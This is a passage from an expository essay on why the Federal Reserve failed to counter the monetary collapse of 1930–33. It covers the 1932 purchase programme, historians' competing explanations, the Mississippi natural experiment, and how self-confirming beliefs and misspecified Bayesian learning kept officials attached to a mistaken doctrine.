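The conference voted unanimously to "continue an easy money policy" and to sell some of the Fed's securities when it could do so without disturbance. Eugene Meyer, the head of the Board, said the world was in the worst economic condition he had ever seen and warned that people already accused the Fed of causing deflation. Calkins replied that sales could not count as a major change, because the resolution provided for continuing easy money. By April the Fed's holdings had fallen from $647 million to $600 million.

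Harrison's committee tried again that summer. According to the minutes of a meeting on 11 August, it wanted authority to buy more securities if necessary (Federal Reserve, 1931). The Fed's holdings rose by only $59 million between July and October.

### The rate rise of October 1931

On 21 September 1931 Britain left the gold standard. Foreigners expected the United States to follow and began to withdraw their American bank deposits in gold. Wheelock reports that the country lost $727 million of gold, or 15 percent of its stock, within six weeks.

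The Fed raised the New York discount rate from 1.5 to 3.5 percent, hoping higher interest rates would persuade foreigners to keep their money in America. Observers praised the decision as proof that the Fed would defend the dollar, and the gold outflow stopped. But American depositors were still taking cash out of their banks, and the banks now had to pay more to replace it.

Between mid-September and late February, member banks borrowed an extra $572 million from the Fed. Their reserves still fell by $540 million, or 22 percent, and would have fallen by over $1.1 billion without the borrowing. The Fed bought almost no government securities to replace the lost reserves, and the fall in the money stock accelerated.

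Reliance on the borrowing gauge cannot explain this decision. By October member banks owed the Fed $614 million, and the New York City banks, which had owed nothing in July, owed $74 million. Strong would have called the national figure a sign of pressure. For once the Fed's gauge and the money stock both indicated tight money, but officials gave priority to gold. They said they lacked the reserves to buy securities, a claim historians dispute.

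### The purchase programme of 1932

Early in 1932 Congress removed the obstacle that officials had cited by passing the Glass-Steagall Act, which let the Reserve Banks back their notes with government securities. The law had previously required gold or commercial paper. The Fed began buying securities at a modest pace on 24 February and considered a much larger programme on 12 April.

The Federal Reserve's (1932) minutes of the April meeting show how far opinion had moved. Meyer said it was time for the Fed to use its powers more fully. Miller, who had strongly condemned the 1927 purchases, wanted it to use its resources "courageously". Ogden Mills, the Treasury secretary, said that for a great central bank to stand by with a 70 percent gold reserve was "almost inconceivable and almost unforgivable". In a discussion of discount rates, someone even suggested that the money supply mattered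 more than rates in the present situation.

Other governors still thought the trouble was mainly psychological. Roy Young of Boston doubted that banks would cooperate, and cited 1931 as a sign of the "futility" of buying government securities. That year was a poor test because the Fed's holdings had grown by only $86 million between January and October. Ten governors voted for the programme, and only Young voted against it.

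*A Lesson from the Great Depression that the Fed Might Have Learned* (Bordo and Sinha, 2016) describes the plan as purchases of $100 million a week for five weeks. In May the Fed authorised another $500 million. Historians disagree about why it acted, though the two explanations that follow may both be right. Friedman and Schwartz, whose 1963 history of American money revived the quantity-theory account of the Depression, thought the Fed wanted to head off radical legislation, including a bill to create $2.4 billion of paper money. Allan Meltzer, a later historian of the Fed, noted that the purchases also fitted the Riefler-Burgess doctrine, because borrowing and short-term interest rates were high.

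Between 24 February and 27 July the Fed bought $1.1 billion of securities, but member banks' reserves rose by only $194 million. Banks used more than $300 million to repay the Fed. Most of the remainder, roughly $600 million, replaced gold that had gone abroad and cash that depositors had withdrawn. Meanwhile, people kept turning deposits into currency and banks kept building up reserves, so the multiplier fell and the money stock fell with it.

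An official could conclude from these figures that the programme had failed, or that it had prevented a much worse collapse, since without it the banks would have had to find about $900 million elsewhere or cut their lending. The Fed's staff drew the second conclusion in a memorandum included in the *Report of Open Market Operations to Meeting of Open Market Policy Conference* (1932), prepared for a meeting on 14 July. They credited the purchases with checking the decline in deposits and preventing further "drastic" deflation of credit, but added that the ultimate purpose, an increase in bank lending, "has not yet been achieved".

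By then the Fed was already slowing its purchases. It had bought $81 million of securities in the week ending 18 May but only $20 million in the week ending 13 July. In June the committee in charge had decided to buy just enough to keep banks' excess reserves, the amount above the legal minimum, between $200 million and $250 million. This target had much the same defect as the borrowing rule. If a new scare led banks to hoard reserves, their excess reserves would rise, and the Fed would have reason to buy less.

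Harrison followed the same reasoning in remarks to his directors, which Romer and Romer quote. In May he said that once reserves were high enough, "we shall probably have done our part", and that it was "another problem" if banks failed to lend. In July he saw no sense in buying securities merely to offset the hoarding of currency, which he called "an impossible task". According to the quantity theory, offsetting hoarding was what the Fed most needed to do.

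The twelve Reserve Banks also shared the purchases unevenly. New York took $317 million of the securities bought between mid-April and mid-July, $81 million more than its quota, although its reserve ratio had fallen to 49 percent. Boston, with a ratio of 66 percent, took $23 million less than its quota. Hsieh and Romer (2001), in *Was the Federal Reserve Fettered?*, blame the end of the programme on a flawed model of monetary policy and on conflict among the Reserve Banks. Bordo and Sinha add that many officials feared inflation, some worried about gold, and Congress adjourned in July.

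The economy began to improve after the Fed had given up on the programme. Bordo and Sinha report that the broad money stock, M2, stopped falling and that industrial production and output later began to grow. They also find that Treasury yields fell sharply around the start of the programme, by 1.14 percentage points on medium-term notes and 0.42 on long-term bonds. The fall in yields is better evidence of the programme's effect than the recovery, which could have had other causes. In their model, a longer programme announced in advance would have raised output growth considerably more, but that estimate depends on their assumption that most households had little access to long-term bonds.

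Excess reserves kept rising, reaching $526 million in December. When the governors met on 4 January 1933, Harrison set out the arguments for and against reducing the Fed's securities. According to the minutes (Federal Reserve, 1933), his first argument for reducing them was that the purchases had been meant to check deflation by reducing banks' debts and creating substantial excess reserves. The Fed had done both. Within weeks depositors were again withdrawing gold and currency on a large scale, and the money stock resumed its fall. The new president, Franklin Roosevelt, stopped the run by closing every bank in the country.

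## Was the doctrine to blame?

The minutes record the reasons officials gave for refusing to buy securities, but they do not prove that the theory caused the refusals. People can sincerely give one reason for a decision that had another cause. If the Fed failed because its ablest leader had died, or because it was short of gold, other institutions have less to learn from its ideas about money. Historians have argued for both of these causes and several others.

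### Strong's death

Irving Fisher told a congressional committee in 1935 that the Depression was so severe because "Governor Strong had died and his policies died with him". Friedman and Schwartz revived this argument in 1963. As Wheelock recounts it, they thought Strong would have recognised the banking crisis of autumn 1930 and had the standing to persuade the other Reserve Banks to follow him. He had experience of panics, having headed a committee in 1907 that worked out for the financier J. P. Morgan which firms could survive with help. After his death, power moved from New York to other Reserve Banks, whose officials, in Friedman and Schwartz's view, understood less.

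Strong's statements support both sides. He said in 1922 that credit should never become a means of promoting speculation or depressing prices. But he told Congress in 1926 that using credit policy to stop a fall in prices "may do more harm than good" if credit had not caused the fall. He also saw benefits in the deflation of 1920–21, which he believed had left the country with a monetary basis as sound as any in the world.

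The Fed's actions before and after Strong's death are easier to compare. In the 1920s it offset movements of gold and currency to keep bank reserves steady, and it continued to do so after he died, until the autumn of 1931. It also seems to have kept using Strong's borrowing thresholds to guide its purchases. Elmus Wicker concluded from such evidence that Strong's death changed little, as did Karl Brunner and Allan Meltzer. Peter Temin called his death "a minor event in the history of the Great Depression".

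Strong set his thresholds with ordinary recessions in mind, however, and he might have dropped them in a catastrophe. Wheelock himself thinks the Fed would have done somewhat more in 1930 if New York had still been in charge. *Doctrinal Determinants, Domestic and International, of Federal Reserve Policy 1914-1933* (Eichengreen 2014) describes George Harrison as sharing most of Strong's views but being less forceful and more willing to defer to colleagues who judged policy by short-term interest rates. So Strong's death probably did weaken the Fed's response. But it did so because most of the other governors believed money was already easy, so this explanation also depends on the doctrine.

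### The gold standard

Eichengreen and Temin are among the historians who put the most weight on gold. In his 2014 paper, Eichengreen treats gold standard doctrine as one of several doctrines that guided the Fed. Under it, a central bank protects the currency's value in gold before anything else. It tightens credit when gold leaves the country and lets wages and prices fall as far as necessary.

Gold does not explain why the Fed held back in 1930. The country was gaining gold that year, which by the usual rules was a reason to ease credit. Officials also did not always follow those rules. The country lost about $100 million of gold in the last two months of 1929, but the Fed still bought securities to protect New York's banks after the crash. However, Eichengreen leaves open whether the Fed would have had enough gold for the much larger purchases needed to stop prices falling.

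October 1931 is a harder case. Officials said they had too little "free gold", or gold beyond what the law required them to hold. The law required 40 percent gold backing for banknotes and allowed only gold or commercial paper behind the other 60 percent. A Reserve Bank that had issued $100 million of notes but had only $20 million of commercial paper therefore needed $80 million of gold behind the notes instead of $40 million. Buying securities could make the shortage worse, because banks used the proceeds to repay their loans from the Reserve Banks and took back the paper they had pledged.

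Friedman and Schwartz replied that the Fed had enough gold and that the Board could have temporarily suspended the requirement. Wicker suggests a different worry, that large purchases would have made foreigners doubt the dollar and restarted the gold outflow. Congress had insisted on commercial paper because of the real bills doctrine, so the doctrine was partly responsible for any shortage of free gold.

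Congress relaxed the rule in February 1932, and the Fed then bought $1 billion of securities. If gold really limited the Fed, these purchases should have made investors expect a devaluation. Hsieh and Romer (2006), in *Was the Federal Reserve Constrained by the Gold Standard*, looked for this expectation in forward exchange rates, the prices at which traders agree today to exchange currencies on a later date. Traders who expect a devaluation will pay less than today's price for dollars delivered later. Hsieh and Romer found virtually no sign of such expectations in forward rates or in the gaps between interest rates, and little sign in the financial press or the Fed's own records.

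Bordo, Choudhri and Schwartz (2002), in *Was Expansionary Monetary Policy Feasible During the Great Contraction?*, argue that the gold standard constrained monetary policy in small countries with small gold reserves, whereas the United States had massive reserves. In their model, open-market purchases either between October 1930 and February 1931 or between September 1931 and January 1932 would have averted the banking panics without endangering the dollar's link to gold. This result depends on the model, and we cannot infer from the calm markets of spring 1932 how investors would have behaved the previous autumn, just after Britain had left gold.

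Eichengreen answers that it does not matter whether a gold crisis was close in 1932. The country had lost more than $400 million of gold by early summer, and officials were used to tightening when gold flowed out. On this account, the Fed could have kept buying, but its officials' belief about gold stopped them. Their working theory would still have caused the halt, though that theory was not real bills. Eichengreen's claim is harder to test than the one Hsieh and Romer examined, because officials can follow a habit without recording any fear of a crisis.

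### Bankers' interests

In *Monetary Policy, Loan Liquidation, and Industrial Conflict* (1984), Epstein and Ferguson argue that the Fed started and stopped the 1932 programme largely to suit commercial banks. In their account, bankers at first favoured liquidation and lower wages. The sharp rise in interest rates in late 1931 then cut the value of banks' bonds and threatened many banks with ruin, so bankers began asking the Fed to support bond prices. Russell Leffingwell, a partner at J. P. Morgan, became a leading lobbyist for the programme, although he had held very different views a few months before.

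By the summer, short-term interest rates were so low that banks earned very little on short-term securities. Banks in Boston and Chicago held unusually large amounts of these securities, and the governors of the Boston and Chicago Reserve Banks were early critics of the programme. Low bank earnings explain this pattern more neatly than the real bills doctrine does. Epstein and Ferguson also found documents that do not fit the doctrine well. Harrison pressed to loosen the rules that tied banknotes to commercial paper, and a memorandum of February 1932 convinced Epstein and Ferguson that W. Randolph Burgess no longer believed in the rule named after him, if he ever had.

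Philip Coelho and Gary Santoni questioned the part about profits, finding no statistical evidence that the purchases reduced bank profits. Epstein and Ferguson replied with evidence that bankers thought low interest rates had hurt them, which would be enough to make them lobby. They also ran a regression that linked the Fed's policy to the price of bank shares, but had too little confidence in it to include it in their main argument. The Chicago Reserve Bank had another reason for caution. One of the city's large banks was close to failure and, according to Eichengreen, the Reserve Bank wanted to save its gold.

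Their case is more speculative for 1930 and 1931. They point out that depositors were moving money from small failing banks to larger ones, so large banks could gain from tight money while defending it with the real bills doctrine. This would help explain why the doctrine had powerful supporters, but it would not show that officials were insincere about it.

Gary Anderson, William Shughart and Robert Tollison went much further in 1988, claiming that the Fed let the money supply contract to destroy banks outside the System for the benefit of its members. Their evidence was that non-member banks lost more deposits in states with a representative on the House Banking Committee. Wheelock finds this unconvincing, because the Fed had no good way to steer reserves towards or away from particular states. Non-members did make up 75 percent of the banks that suspended between 1930 and 1933, but the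 ratio of non-member to member suspensions had been higher in the 1920s.

### Disagreement about which doctrine

Historians who blame the Fed's ideas disagree about which ones were at fault. Hetzel, Humphrey and Tavlas, in *Carl Snyder, the Real Bills Doctrine, and the New York Fed*, describe real bills views as dominant. Glock (2019), in *The "Riefler-Keynes" Doctrine and Federal Reserve Policy in the Great Depression*, argues that newer theories had a large influence from the start of the slump. In his account, these theories led officials to focus on lowering long-term interest rates and getting banks to invest in long-term assets, and to ignore other signs that money was tight. David Beckworth, interviewing Glock for the Mercatus Center, likened this approach to quantitative easing, the large-scale bond buying by central banks in recent years.

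Some of the evidence already described fits Glock's account. George Norris said in June 1930 that "a better bond market" would not cure the slump, presumably in answer to someone who hoped it would. Epstein and Ferguson conclude that a major aim of the 1932 purchases was to raise the price of railway bonds. But long-term rates and risky bond yields were less reassuring than short-term rates, so an official who watched them had more reason to act. Glock's thesis may therefore describe the officials who wanted purchases better than those who blocked them. If Glock is right, the Fed still had a mistaken operating doctrine, but it was not simply a leftover from 1913.

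The real bills doctrine also has defenders. Hortlund (2006), in *In Defense of the Real Bills Doctrine*, agrees with the economist Richard Timberlake that the gold standard did not constrain the Fed, but rejects his claim that real bills caused the contraction. Timberlake published a reply. In the doctrine's favour, it permits a central bank, if taken literally, to lend whenever a bank brings good commercial paper, even in a panic, though at least one Reserve Bank that professed the doctrine was stricter than that.

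### Two policies in one state

The Fed's organisers split Mississippi between two districts, putting the southern half under the Atlanta Reserve Bank and the northern half under St. Louis. Atlanta followed a rule associated with the Victorian banking writer Walter Bagehot, to lend freely in a panic to sound banks that had run short of cash, and had done so in four panics before 1929. St. Louis held to the real bills doctrine and lent sparingly. It sometimes refused to lend even against collateral that met the legal conditions. When it did lend, it demanded an equal amount of government securities as extra collateral, so a bank had to hand over $2 of its best assets to get $1 in cash.

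Richardson and Troost (2009), in *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression*, used this boundary as a natural experiment. Separating the effect of the Fed's policy from everything else that changed in those years is very hard with national figures. In Mississippi, banks on both sides of the line served similar cotton-growing counties under the same state laws and examiners. Neither Reserve Bank had chosen its policy with Mississippi in mind, since the state was a small part of each district. Few of the state's banks belonged to the Fed, but the others borrowed from larger banks that did, so the Reserve Banks' policies still affected them.

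Panic reached Mississippi in December 1930, six weeks after Caldwell and Company, the largest financial group in the South, collapsed in Nashville on 7 November. On 19 December state officials closed three banks, and the next day a larger bank turned itself over to them after its president died suspiciously. Runs spread through the state within a week, and 49 banks closed. Deposits fell by nearly 30 percent at a time of year when they normally rose by 20 to 30 percent as farmers deposited the money from their harvest.

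The two Reserve Banks had already reacted to Caldwell's failure in opposite ways. In the first three weeks, Atlanta's discount-window loans across its whole district rose by $2.8 million, while St. Louis's fell by $2.1 million.

Between July 1930 and June 1931, 14 percent of the banks on Atlanta's side of Mississippi suspended business, at least temporarily, compared with almost 40 percent on St. Louis's side. The shares that closed for good were 7 and 19 percent. Richardson and Troost estimated each bank's daily risk of failure, allowing for factors such as its cash, its capital and its county's economy. They put the average during the crisis at 1.74 failures a day per thousand banks, and at 2.43 if Atlanta had not intervened. Across six versions of their model, the panic raised the sum of a bank's daily risks over the 155-day crisis by 36 to 43 percentage points, and Atlanta's policy lowered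 it for its own banks by 28 to 37 points. The result held for counties near the boundary alone. They found no clear difference between the two sides in the waves of failures of 1931 and 1933.

The plain number of banks in business gives a less dramatic picture. These counts come from July issues of a bankers' directory and also reflect mergers and new banks:

| Period | Policies of the two Reserve Banks | Banks on Atlanta's side | Banks on St. Louis's side |
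|---|---|---|---|
| July 1929 to July 1930 | Different, but no panic | 141 to 127 (down 10%) | 169 to 167 (down 1%) |
| July 1930 to July 1931 | Different, with a panic | 127 to 114 (down 10%) | 167 to 136 (down 19%) |
| July 1931 to July 1933 | Similar | 114 to 97 (down 15%) | 136 to 115 (down 15%) |
| All four years | | 141 to 97 (down 31%) | 169 to 115 (down 32%) |

In the year of the panic, St. Louis's side lost banks at nearly twice the rate of Atlanta's. At Atlanta's rate, about 14 more of its banks would have been in business in July 1931. But over the four years the two sides lost almost the same share of their banks, so a sceptic could conclude that Atlanta's lending achieved nothing in the end.

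The four-year totals are a poor test of that, because the policies differed for only half the period. In July 1931 St. Louis eased its collateral rules and began to lend more, and the two sides then lost banks at the same rate, as one would expect if policy mattered. Before the panic, Atlanta's side had also had a worse year than St. Louis's, when the main employers in two southern towns closed and brought down nearby banks. In the totals, that year roughly offsets St. Louis's bad year during the panic.

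Atlanta's side did not lose more banks than St. Louis's after July 1931, as it should have if Atlanta had only postponed failures. A more serious objection is that the weakest southern banks may have already failed before the panic, leaving stronger ones to face it. The examiners' reports make this less likely. Of the 67 banks that suspended on St. Louis's side during the panic, 37 had good assets, compared with 3 of 12 on Atlanta's side, so many northern banks seem to have closed for lack of cash even though their loans were sound. The counts still cannot show how many banks Atlanta's policy would have saved over several years, because St. Louis did not keep its own policy long enough for a comparison.

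The closures also seem to have hurt trade. Richardson and Troost found that wholesale trade fell more in counties where banks had closed permanently during the panic. They found no such link for closures at other times.

The Mississippi experiment concerns emergency loans to banks. It does not directly test the Fed's larger failure, buying too few securities, because neither Reserve Bank bought enough to affect the wider economy. St. Louis also turned away good commercial paper, so its policy was harsher than the real bills doctrine required. But both Reserve Banks worked under the same Federal Reserve Act and gold standard, and they chose differently because their leaders had different ideas and experience. Mississippi is probably the best evidence that officials' beliefs affected how many banks survived.

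### The rest of Atlanta's border

Jalil's *Monetary Intervention Really Did Mitigate Banking Panics During the Great Depression* (2012) extended the comparison to Atlanta's borders with the St. Louis, Richmond, Cleveland and Dallas districts. He grouped 356 counties within 50 miles of those borders into eleven pairs of neighbouring areas. The counties had 1,461 banks at the start of 1929. After he allowed for differences between counties, the share of banks that suspended was 7.4 percentage points lower on Atlanta's side in 1929 and 4.4 points lower in 1930. By his estimates, Atlanta's policy reduced suspensions by 32 to 48 percent in some regions. He found no significant effect from 1931 onward.

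Jalil's result for 1929 is hard to interpret because Bagehot's rule should make a difference only in a panic, and the Depression's first great wave of bank failures came at the end of 1930. The larger gap in 1929 than in 1930 might mean that Atlanta's border counties were healthier for some other reason. Caldwell's collapse, on Atlanta's side of Tennessee, partly explains why the gap was smaller in 1930. When Jalil left out the surrounding counties, the 1930 gap rose to 9.2 points. Even so, the simple suspension rates for 1930 favoured Atlanta in only six of the eleven pairs.

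Jalil also found that Atlanta's reserve position held steady through November and December 1930, so its lending does not seem to have strained its gold reserves. He thinks depositors often calmed down once they saw the money. During a panic in Florida in July 1929, Atlanta flew $1 million in cash to Tampa, and a newspaper reported that the "huge stacks" in the tellers' cages had a reassuring effect. According to Richardson and Troost, banks repaid Atlanta's emergency loans, and Atlanta made a profit on them.

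Jalil doubts that St. Louis's change of policy fully explains why the gap disappeared after 1930. The other Reserve Banks on the border did not adopt Atlanta's approach, yet the gap closed there too. He thinks that by then more of the failing banks were insolvent, with assets worth less than their debts, so a loan of cash could no longer save them. Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason had argued in 2003 that weak finances explained most failures among the Fed's member banks, and that emergency lending would have done little good. Richardson and Troost reproduced their model for Mississippi and found that both weak finances and Atlanta's lending mattered. If Jalil is right about the later years, the Fed's inaction in 1930 was especially harmful, because many of the banks in trouble then could still have recovered.

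### How much the doctrine explains

The belief that money was easy best explains why the Fed did so little from early 1930 to September 1931, and the evidence for this is strong. The country was gaining gold for much of that time, and the Fed had the power to buy securities. Officials who opposed purchases argued at length that cheap money could not help. Strong's death mattered mainly because it gave those officials more say.

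The same belief does not explain the rate rise of October 1931, and no one has convincingly separated the plausible causes of the 1932 programme's end.

By a very rough estimate, the mistake about easy money directly accounts for at most around a third of the monetary collapse. M1 fell by about a tenth over 1930 and 1931 combined, while the money stock fell by about a third by 1933. The mistake's share would be much larger if Bordo and colleagues are right that purchases in 1930 would have prevented the international crises that followed. Their claim is plausible, but it rests on a simulation and deserves only moderate confidence.

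Wheelock concludes that no single cause explains the Fed's failure, but that the most important causes were its devotion to the gold standard and its reliance on misleading guides to policy. Both were part of the Fed's operating doctrine, since officials counted a loss of gold among the dangers. Defined this broadly, the doctrine probably explains most of the failure. The real bills doctrine and the Riefler-Burgess rule explain a smaller part, mainly in the two years before Britain left the gold standard.

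## Why the evidence did not correct the theory

By the summer of 1931, Fed officials had seen two years of falling output, falling prices and failing banks, and most of them still thought money was easy. The Fed's record contains examples of at least five ways an institution can become locked into a mistaken theory, none of which depends on bad faith or unusual stupidity.

### Gauges that suited the theory

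An institution cannot measure everything, so its staff use their theory of the danger to decide what to measure. Humphrey concludes from the Fed's case that policymakers "observe only what they are predisposed to see". Officials who believed that trade determines the money stock had little reason to calculate that stock, and the Fed published no series on it. When officials wanted a broad total, they used bank credit (banks' loans and investments).

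Money and credit are easy to confuse, because a bank usually creates a deposit when it makes a loan. But they can move apart. If customers shift funds from demand deposits to time deposits, for instance, M1 falls although the bank's loans have not changed. Lauchlin Currie's figures, which Hetzel and colleagues reproduce, show how far apart they moved:

| Period | Bank credit | Money stock |
|---|---|---|
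| Three years to 1929 | Up 13.5% | Up 4.5% |
| 1930 and 1931 | Up 1% | Down 10% |

An official who watched credit saw a boom and then a pause, but would have seen slow growth and then a collapse by watching the money supply instead.

Bayes' rule shows how much a reading should change someone's belief. Let E be the hypothesis that money is easy, T the hypothesis that it is tight, and R a reading on some gauge. P(E | R) is the probability of E once the reading is known. Then

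P(E | R) / P(T | R) = [P(E) / P(T)] × [P(R | E) / P(R | T)]

The left side is the odds after the reading, and the first bracket is the odds before it. The second bracket is the probability of the reading under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If the reading is equally likely under both, that bracket equals one and the odds do not change.

Suppose an official starts with odds of 4 to 1 that money is easy, and then banks' borrowing from the Fed drops almost to zero. Suppose also that such a drop has a 90 percent chance of happening if the Fed has made money easy, and the same chance if money is tight because a slump is shrinking loans and deposits, since banks repay the Fed then too. Because the drop is equally likely in both cases, the new odds are 4 × 0.9/0.9, which is still 4 to 1, and a year of such readings would not change them.

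Now suppose the official thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that banks would repay the Fed when money is tight. Each low reading then triples his odds that money is easy. After two months of low readings, his odds are 36 to 1 if he treats each month as separate evidence. His arithmetic is correct, but he has overlooked that banks also repay the Fed when nobody wants to borrow from them.

### A slump the theory expected

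Better figures on money might not have changed the mind of an official who believed the real bills doctrine. Real income fell by 11 percent in 1930 and another 9 percent in 1931, and prices fell by more than a tenth, so the value of trade dropped by roughly a quarter or more. The real bills equation, M = PQ, implied that the money stock should have fallen by the same proportion. An official who saw that it had fallen by only 10 percent could have concluded that there was too much money.

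The slump itself did not count against the doctrine either, because officials could always explain a bad outcome as the bust that follows a boom. Hetzel and colleagues give this as one reason the Fed did not learn from its early mistakes. By the doctrine's logic, a worse slump meant that the earlier speculation had been worse than anyone had thought. The quantity theory also predicted that the slump would go on if the Fed did little, so the slump's persistence could not help anyone choose between the two theories.

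The boom theory seemed to make one testable prediction, that a credit boom should raise prices, but the usual price indexes had barely moved in the 1920s. At a conference in Chicago in January 1932, the economist Chester Phillips raised this with Carl Snyder, the New York Reserve Bank's statistician, who had just presented a version of the theory. Snyder answered that the indexes were too narrow because they left out wages, real estate and shares. Share prices had soared. But under Snyder's rule, a rise in the price of commodities, land or stocks could each be a sign of a credit boom, so an economist can find a boom before almost any slump.

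### Remedies too weak to judge

Officials could still have tested the doctrine by buying government securities, the remedy they expected to fail. They had bought a small amount in 1931, and both Roy Young and George Harrison later treated the disappointing results as evidence that purchases did not work. Harrison said in April 1932 that the banks "would not use the excess reserves" they had received the year before. But because the purchases were small, it was very hard to tell whether the remedy was useless or the Fed had bought too little.

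An invented example shows how hard. Suppose monthly output growth varies randomly around its average with a standard deviation, or typical deviation, of 3 percentage points. A programme of purchases adds d points to growth in every month that it runs. Averaging over n months shrinks the random error to 3/√n, which statisticians call the standard error. By a common convention, an effect stands out when it is at least twice the standard error. The number of months needed is therefore

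n = (2 × 3 / d)²

A programme that adds 0.2 points a month needs 900 months, or 75 years. Making it ten times stronger, so that it adds 2 points a month, cuts the wait to 9 months, a hundredth as long.

Both figures are optimistic because they assume that months are independent and that someone knows how the economy would have done without the purchases. Even if both assumptions hold, an effect of exactly two standard errors has only a 50% chance of being detected, because luck is as likely to lower the measured average as to raise it. A five-month trial, about as long as the Fed's purchases in 1932, would need an effect of 2.7 points a month.

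Nine months of the weak programme would show no clear benefit about 98 percent of the time if purchases are useless and about 96 percent of the time if they work. By Bayes' rule, that result should raise the odds that purchases are useless by a factor of only 1.01. The same result after nine months of the strong programme would roughly double those odds. Young and Harrison drew a firm conclusion from a trial much more like the weak programme.

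The doctrine also gave officials reasons to keep their trials small. Romer and Romer find that opponents of purchases in 1930 feared that an expansion with little effect would damage the Fed's credibility and weaken later attempts. Two years later Harrison told his directors that it had seemed best "not to use our ammunition" until banks and businesses were likely to respond. He had already said that a large operation was pointless without "a reasonable chance that the member banks would utilize the funds". According to Hetzel and colleagues, he considered such an operation hopeless when banks were losing reserves and the money stock was shrinking. So Harrison ruled out a large trial in the conditions where the Fed's doctrine and the quantity theory disagreed most.

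### Blame and the law

The real bills doctrine was also comfortable for the people who ran the Fed, because it implied that a central bank that responded only to the needs of trade could not cause inflation or deflation. Humphrey suggests that this "perhaps" explains some of the doctrine's appeal. The caution is sensible, since people can believe a convenient theory for honest reasons.

Under the doctrine, officials could be at fault for creating too much credit, and Adolph Miller could still blame the purchases of 1927 for the crash. But they could hardly be at fault for creating too little when businesses were not asking for any. In April 1932 Harrison said that the Reserve Banks "cannot by themselves bring about inflation, or raise prices". This thinking outlasted the collapse. Romer and Romer report that in December 1937, during a new recession, the Federal Open Market Committee concluded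 that effective action should come from "outside the field of the System's various monetary powers".

Officials had another reason not to doubt the doctrine. The Federal Reserve Act was built on it, so an official who questioned the doctrine was also questioning his legal duty. In the later 1920s Representative James G. Strong challenged the doctrine with a bill to make stable prices an explicit goal. Economists from the Fed, which worked by the doctrine, testified against the bill. Influential congressmen found them convincing, and the bill failed.

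This was probably the weakest of the five obstacles. The Act also allowed open market purchases, and Congress loosened the Act's collateral rules in 1932.

### Learning with a wrong model

Statisticians and economists have studied a more general form of the Fed's problem, in which someone learns from data carefully and without bias, but the true theory is not among those they are considering.

If the true theory is among them, his beliefs normally close in on it as data accumulate. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens if it is not. Under certain conditions, the learner's beliefs end up within a limited set of the theories he considered. The set may contain several theories, and his beliefs may never settle among them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*,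 prove a more general result that also identifies the theories on which beliefs concentrate. They are the ones with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth:

K(θ) = E[ln(p(Y) / q_θ(Y))]

Here p(Y) is the true probability of an observation Y, q_θ(Y) is the probability theory θ assigns to it, and E is the average over observations drawn from p. K is zero if the theory gets every probability right and large if it treats common events as rare.

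Suppose that after a month of low interest rates, output falls 70 percent of the time. An official considers only two possibilities, 20 percent and 40 percent, and at first thinks them equally likely. K is about 0.58 for the first and 0.18 for the second, so his beliefs will move towards 40 percent. After only 20 such months, with output falling in 14 of them, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 2,900 to 1 in favour of 40 percent. More data will make him more confident in that figure, even though the true one is 70 percent.

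This official only observes, so his beliefs do not affect the data. A central bank acts on its beliefs, and its actions help produce the data from which it learns. A self-confirming belief is a false belief that survives because the actions based on it produce only data consistent with it.

Sargent (2008), in his presidential address to the American Economic Association, gives a formal definition of a self-confirming equilibrium. A government chooses the policy that is best according to its own model, and the model correctly predicts what happens under that policy. In simplified notation,

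f(y | v*, θ₀) = f(y | v*, ρ)

where f is the probability of outcomes y, v* is the chosen policy, θ₀ is the government's model and ρ is the true one. For policies the government has not chosen, the two sides may differ, and it will see nothing to make it suspect so.

Sargent has used the idea to study American inflation after the Second World War. *The conquest of American inflation*, a summary of his book on the subject, compares two explanations based on what policymakers believed about the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and unemployment. *Self-Confirming Equilibria*, an online QuantEcon lecture based on the book, gives a numerical example. In the example, unemployment actually averages 5 percent minus any surprise inflation, meaning inflation above what the public expected. The government doesn't know that expectations matter. It fits a line to past figures and finds that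 unemployment equals 10 minus inflation. The slope is real, because chance errors in controlling inflation do surprise people and briefly lower unemployment.

The government dislikes inflation and unemployment equally. According to its model, the best choice is 5 percent inflation, which should bring 5 percent unemployment. The public comes to expect 5 percent inflation, so on average there is no surprise, and unemployment is 5 percent, as the government predicted. The model also predicts that zero inflation would mean 10 percent unemployment, so the government never tries that policy and never learns that unemployment would still be 5 percent once the public expected zero inflation.

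The result also depends on which variable it uses to predict the other. If it predicts inflation from unemployment instead of the reverse, it concludes that the unemployment rate equals 25 percent minus twice the inflation rate. It then chooses 10 percent inflation, and unemployment is still 5 percent.

A successful policy can hide a danger in a similar way. QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest* follows a 2025 paper by Sargent and Williams on why the Fed was slow to raise interest rates when inflation surged in 2021. For decades the Fed had acted quickly against inflation, which made bursts of inflation short and seemingly unrelated to how hard the economy was running. A Fed that mistook these results of its own policy for facts about the economy would expect the new inflation to fade by itself. In the lecture's simulation, a Fed that still held its beliefs of January 2000 would have raised its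 rate well above 4 percent before the actual Fed moved at all. But the simulation doesn't let the Fed update its beliefs during 2020 and 2021, so part of the simulated Fed's slowness is built in. Other economists blame government borrowing and spending instead.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, join these two lines of work. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, people act in the best way given their beliefs, and their beliefs are the best fit, among those they consider possible, to the data that their actions produce. For a single decision maker with no private information, the measure of fit is

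K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) E[ln(Q(Y | x) / Q_θ(Y | x))]

In the sum over possible actions x, σ(x) is how often the person takes action x, Q is the true probability of the result, and Q_θ is its probability according to theory θ. An action the person never takes has zero weight, so a theory can be completely wrong about it and still fit perfectly. Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one such equilibrium exists in the games they study, and that if people's behaviour settles down, it settles on one of them.

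People can also reach such an equilibrium after trying every action. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor praises good performances and criticises bad ones, but the students' results depend only on chance. After a bad performance the next one is usually better, whatever the instructor says. An instructor who overlooks this concludes that criticism helps and praise hurts, and becomes too critical. Teaching more students doesn't correct the mistake. Central bankers can make a similar mistake if they buy securities mainly when depositors are fleeing. Conditions will often get worse after the purchases, and officials who forget why they bought may decide that buying doesn't help.

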